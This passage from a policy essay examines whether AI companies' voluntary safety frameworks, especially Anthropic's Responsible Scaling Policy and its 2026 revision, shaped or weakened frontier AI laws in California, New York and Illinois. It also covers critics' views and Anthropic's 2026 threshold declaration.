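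Frameworks were a precursor to these laws in a limited sense. Lawmakers adopted the duty to write and publish a framework but let companies choose the capability thresholds and the protections that follow, so the central part of an if-then commitment is still voluntary in California and New York. Some legal duties have little basis in the frameworks. Incident reporting, for example, appears in most of the bills but not necessarily in the Seoul commitments or Anthropic's proposal.

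CSIS's comparison cannot show how much the frameworks influenced the bills. The only company text it includes is Anthropic's proposal, which was written to influence legislators and so unsurprisingly resembles the bills. Many people also worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired a group that helped write the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the expert report behind SB 53. CSIS calls this "coevolution." It also credits President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the source of the computing threshold in most of the state bills.

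### The law arrived before the standards

SB 53 became law two years after Anthropic published the first framework and sixteen months after the Seoul commitments. These dates fit the claim that voluntary practice led to law, but California's legislature had already passed a far stricter bill, SB 1047, by September 2024, when most frameworks did not yet exist. Lawmakers were not waiting for companies to test the ideas first. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 changed the approach. He then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, used its recommendations to expand SB 53. Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, dates the expansion to July 9, 2025.

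Karnofsky had expected voluntary practice to lead to industry standards and outside audits, and then to regulation in late 2026 at the earliest. California passed its law a year after he wrote, before formal standards or regular audits were in place. Illinois then required audits, so the law there is creating the practice that Karnofsky thought would come before regulation.

The missing step helps explain why the laws are so thin. Without an agreed limit on acceptable risk or test for dangerous abilities, it is easier for a legislature to require a company to describe its approach than to prescribe one. But lack of knowledge does not explain why legislators dropped audit requirements, which they knew enough to draft and which Illinois kept.

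### Is a duty to publish enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national law. ARI mainly objects that the law sets no minimum standard. It says SB 53 would not stop a company from writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The law also does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model people are already using.

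ARI also points out that a company can escape an inconvenient promise by publishing a new framework. SB 53 requires the company to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so critics can challenge them, but the company needs nobody's approval. SaferAI found that many promises are too vague for anyone to say when a company has broken them. ARI adds that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

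ARI praises New York's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but this describes the bill before its 2026 amendment. The amended law is open to much of the same criticism as California's.

The case for requiring disclosure first is that governments know too little about frontier AI to be sure which rules will work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they do and what they find, so that later laws can draw on better evidence. The report recommends that California go beyond SB 53 by building up independent assessment and ensuring that the state receives enough information about serious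 incidents.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that SB 53 sets no standards, because a detailed standard written in 2025 might already be obsolete, but it is less convincing on verification. Lawmakers need to learn from events like the Hugging Face attack, yet the reporting duty didn't cover it. California had to use subpoenas, and its complaint alleges that OpenAI answered them with mostly public material and heavily limited descriptions of other incidents. A disclosure law produces useful evidence only if it covers the events that matter and someone can check what companies disclose. Illinois's audits address part of this problem, which gives some support to the hope that a modest law in one state can lead to a stronger one elsewhere.

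Making frameworks enforceable has also given companies a reason to separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company that uses one document for both purposes risks a fine whenever it misses an ambitious goal. It may also want a separate voluntary policy so that it can cover risks the law does not mention, or revise that policy without changing how it complies.

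Separate documents let a company keep experimenting in public, which is the purpose Karnofsky wanted frameworks to serve. But the public may read an ambitious policy while SB 53 enforces a more cautious one. The separation may also not protect a company completely, since California's suit against OpenAI uses other laws to challenge what the state says were misleading safety claims.

### Federal power came from elsewhere

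Congress has not replaced the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to CSIS and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its section on frontier models has the same core duties as the state laws. In July, Obernolte and others proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules on risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress on November 16.

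The Trump administration has taken a different, voluntary approach. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, then said the administration was studying a possible order to ensure that such models were released only after they had "been proven safe." The executive order that followed in June was much weaker, setting up a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government access to their models before release. Five leading developers also have testing agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

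CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold Mythos in April, and that only binding law can guarantee such restraint. But on June 12, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The directive forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government's authority came from export-control law, not from the voluntary testing scheme or any company's safety framework.

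## Have the frameworks made stronger law less likely?

Company safety frameworks did not stop California, New York and Illinois from passing laws, but they may have led legislators to ask for less than they otherwise would have. Critics describe three ways this could happen. The frameworks may reassure lawmakers and the public that strict rules are less necessary. They may also make lawmakers hesitate to demand more than the leading companies already do. And they may have drawn researchers and advocates away from stricter proposals when those proposals had their best chance.

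Five weeks after Anthropic published its first RSP, AI risk researcher Siméon Campos warned that such policies could give false reassurance. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he argued that they lacked core parts of ordinary risk management, understated the danger, and let companies oversell what they were delivering. He particularly disliked the name, and thought "catastrophic scaling" might be a better term if nobody could rule out a 1 percent risk of extinction from models at Anthropic's third safety level. He wanted companies to call the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to explain at the top of each one what it was and wasn't.

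Karnofsky called the policies a robustly good compromise with people who held different views. Campos replied that the policies were a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. Karnofsky had written elsewhere that the world would pause AI now if it were up to him, and Campos asked him to put something similar at the top of the post introducing the policies. Policymakers would then have known that one of the policies' main promoters wanted much more.

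### Do voluntary promises reassure people?

Campos was predicting how policymakers would react, and the best evidence on such reactions comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programs. According to Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the study covered six issues, including a possible ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

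The study did not cover AI, but if its results apply there, joint promises such as the Seoul commitments should do more to head off regulation than any one company's framework. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* explains that joint promises suit companies because when the whole industry makes the same shallow promise, no company loses ground to a rival and all of them get some protection from political pressure.

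However, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) describes a later replication that found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether the experiment had worked as intended, voluntary action reduced support for regulation by less than two points out of 100, and this effect was only marginally significant. The researchers concluded that companies' voluntary efforts were unlikely to have a meaningful effect on public support for regulation.

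That makes it harder to argue that frameworks weaken AI law by reassuring voters. But the replication's conclusion is about the general public, while the original study also tested officials. Officials probably matter more here, because few voters follow the details of a frontier AI bill. The claim that frameworks reassure officials still rests on evidence from another field.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

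On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the most demanding promise in its framework, which was to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter protections are now only recommendations for the industry.

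For example, one capability threshold covers models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry but does not promise to meet it unilaterally. Under that standard, developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups could not misuse or steal the model, which would probably require security around RAND's level 4.

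The new version also added two kinds of public document. Anthropic sets goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and later grades its own progress, but the goals are not hard commitments. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. These reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

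Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. The promise applies if the company has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. It also promised to delay if all its competitors with such models had strong protections and Anthropic did not.

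The company's main reason for the change was competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. The old policy already allowed for this situation by starting with strong protections that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, points out that the company now starts with weaker protections and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

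Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives a second reason. Under the old policy, he writes, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy, but he says the views in the post are his own. His marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also gives him a financial interest in the company.

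A law that copied the old design would also give every developer a reason to underestimate its own models, unless someone else decided when a model had crossed a threshold.

The reaction to version 3.0 also suggests that the policy had reassured some people who worried about AI, though not that it had changed any legislator's mind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP firmly bound the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Habryka's view that these assurances had got critics to stop pressing the employees. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound firmer than they now appeared.

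### Did company practice set a floor or a ceiling?

Karnofsky had hoped that companies' practices would become a floor for regulation if political support was strong, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. In 2026 he judged that requiring companies to have something like an RSP was a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed. But he did not think lawmakers had come close to requiring specific ambitious protections, or pauses under certain conditions.

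Karnofsky explained this partly by what he had seen in policy discussions, where people cared enormously about whether a safety practice was feasible without unduly slowing the industry. That made it much easier to require things companies already did. His explanation comes close to conceding the critics' claim about a ceiling, but they disagree about the cause. Critics think modest company promises held the law down, while Karnofsky thinks political support was weak anyway and the companies' example helped legislators get as far as they did.

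The history of state bills is inconclusive. SB 1047 suggests that California's legislature was willing to go further when it had fewer company examples to copy, but the governor vetoed the bill. Illinois required audits that few companies had promised, so even if company practice tends to limit what legislators require, they can sometimes go beyond it.

Karnofsky thinks it is easier to require what companies have already committed to. Mowshowitz points out that, if so, a company that drops a commitment makes the corresponding law harder to pass. Karnofsky answers that companies should do more useful things that do not slow them down, since lawmakers can then make more of them compulsory. This could steadily raise standards, but it is unlikely to lead to a law that makes companies pause, because a pause would slow them down.

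Karnofsky has not given up on stricter law, and he wants companies to keep publishing ambitious recommendations in case political support grows. Anthropic's new policy also says that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough. That system would be much stronger than any of the state laws, and it is hard to read the policy as claiming that companies can regulate themselves.

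Karnofsky thought regulators could draw two conclusions from the change. They might decide that the companies' statements about safety were empty, since companies did not plan to do what they said was necessary. Or they might decide that even a company that wanted to keep risks low could not do so without regulation. He considered both conclusions mostly true, and thought it better for regulators to know this than for Anthropic to keep a promise that hid it.

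### Would a pause have persuaded lawmakers?

Some supporters of the old policy hoped that a pause would lead to stronger law, because giving up revenue would show that the company took the danger seriously. Karnofsky no longer expects this to work in the current political climate. A company may reach the point where it can't show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous.

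Karnofsky gives Anthropic's experience as an example. In May 2025, the company turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial and other work, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in such circumstances would look alarmist, and that rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

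GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund see more value in the abandoned promise to pause. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and could have spurred action on the competitive problem. They think a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks.

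Their overall view of version 3.0 still became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it was better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. They also valued the new reports, although Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own work.

Their strongest criticism is that if Anthropic cannot slow down because its rivals will not, the obvious remedy is regulation that binds everyone, and the company should campaign harder for it. GovAI found some steps in that direction but thought they fell short of what Anthropic's own reasoning required. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further, arguing that Anthropic treats weak political support as fixed when its chief executive could help change it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

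Anthropic has promised that if it goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because rivals pose similar risks, it will describe what it did to encourage regulation. Critics could then check that account against the company's positions on bills.

### Did the frameworks use up the best chance for stricter law?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the RSP to argue for voluntary if-then commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation. Thomas replied that the aim had been to get such commitments into law by showing that they worked and bringing them closer to an industry standard. He accepted that this had failed, and blamed changing politics, limited adoption by other companies, and the difficulty of setting precise thresholds years in advance. He saw some success in the threshold problem, because companies had discovered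 it before anyone wrote such thresholds into law.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and comments in his own name, is one supporter of RSPs whose view has changed. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he called good RSPs "basically necessary as a first step" and complained that advocates of a pause lacked a coherent policy proposal. He later wrote, in a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the case for RSPs had depended heavily on their becoming regulation, and that this was now "extremely unlikely to happen." California's law requiring companies to publish a framework was already in force, so he presumably meant rules that require protections or pauses when models have dangerous abilities.

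Habryka drew a harsher lesson in the same discussion. He said that in about 2023, people worried about AI could either tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and press for direct limits, or ask for commitments that would take effect only if models became dangerous. He thought most resources had gone into the conditional commitments, and later estimated the share at about 60 percent of talent and funding. He called this "a huge waste of resources." Another commenter thought he was overstating the share, since many researchers had kept working directly on understanding and reducing the risks.

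Karnofsky replied that political support for slowing AI had been disappointing, but that this was an even bigger problem for people who wanted an immediate pause. He had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs. By contrast, he thought California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice contained significant elements of the approach he favored. He also argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been premature, because it would have taken away opportunities to learn about AI safety while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe.

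Habryka answered that he had not been asking for a sudden pause in 2023. He meant measures that would slow AI development gradually, such as legal liability for harm, taxes on AI chips and moratoriums on new data centers. He pointed to SB 1047's liability rules as a sign that stricter proposals had some support.

The record of which laws passed supports Karnofsky's view, but it is a poor test of Habryka's claim. If Habryka is right that most of the effort went into conditional commitments, direct limits had less backing and so were less likely to succeed. But it is far from clear that a few hundred more researchers and advocates could have overcome industry lobbying or changed the governor's mind about SB 1047. Karnofsky notes that RSPs appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak. That makes his original hopes look reasonable, but it also means that any effort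 the policies diverted was lost when it would have been especially valuable.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in a November 10, 2026 amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met its revised policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

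Karnofsky thought that reaching a similar threshold under the old policy would have required the company to protect model weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree. But the requirement depended on what a model could do, so a forecast might not have triggered it.

For this threshold, version 3.0 instead sets out plans for ambitious security research, detailed logging of Anthropic's internal AI development, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic does not have to stop unless one of its narrower promises to delay applies. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, but its contents page still lists the commitments related to competitors.

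The episode shows that, since the February change, a finding that might once have led to a pause can lead to more safety work while development continues. It is weaker evidence about the frameworks' effect on law, because no state law would have required a pause at this point, and nobody knows whether one would have if Anthropic had never published a framework.

Anthropic's message to investors fits its argument that it cannot slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company even if its rivals do not, but that other efforts to control the pace of frontier AI must cover the whole industry. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. A company in that position has strong reasons both to want rules that bind its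 competitors and to resist rules that might slow it more than them.

### Why nobody has measured the effect

No study has yet isolated the effect of company frameworks on AI law. Researchers cannot observe which laws would have passed without the frameworks. They also cannot simply compare places with and without them, because the same few companies operate almost everywhere and publish one framework for all their markets. And there are too few frontier AI laws for a useful statistical comparison.

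Timing does not show whether the frameworks affected the bills. Companies may publish frameworks because they expect regulation and want to shape or prevent it. Frameworks and bills would then appear at about the same time even if the frameworks had no effect on the bills. Malhotra described a similar motive in a Stanford GSB (2019) article, writing that companies in general may regulate themselves to reduce support for stricter rules. Federal politics and industry lobbying also changed over the same period, and some of the same experts worked on both company policies and law.

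An experiment could at least test whether frameworks reassure officials. Researchers could randomly divide legislators and their staff into three groups. One would read a description of the companies' promises, another would read Anthropic's statement that it cannot keep risks low without action by others, and the third would read neither. Researchers would then ask everyone whether they support mandatory audits or a ban on releasing dangerous models. Comparing the answers would show how each text affects officials' opinions, although a legislator who supports a strict rule in a survey may still vote against it after hearing from the industry.
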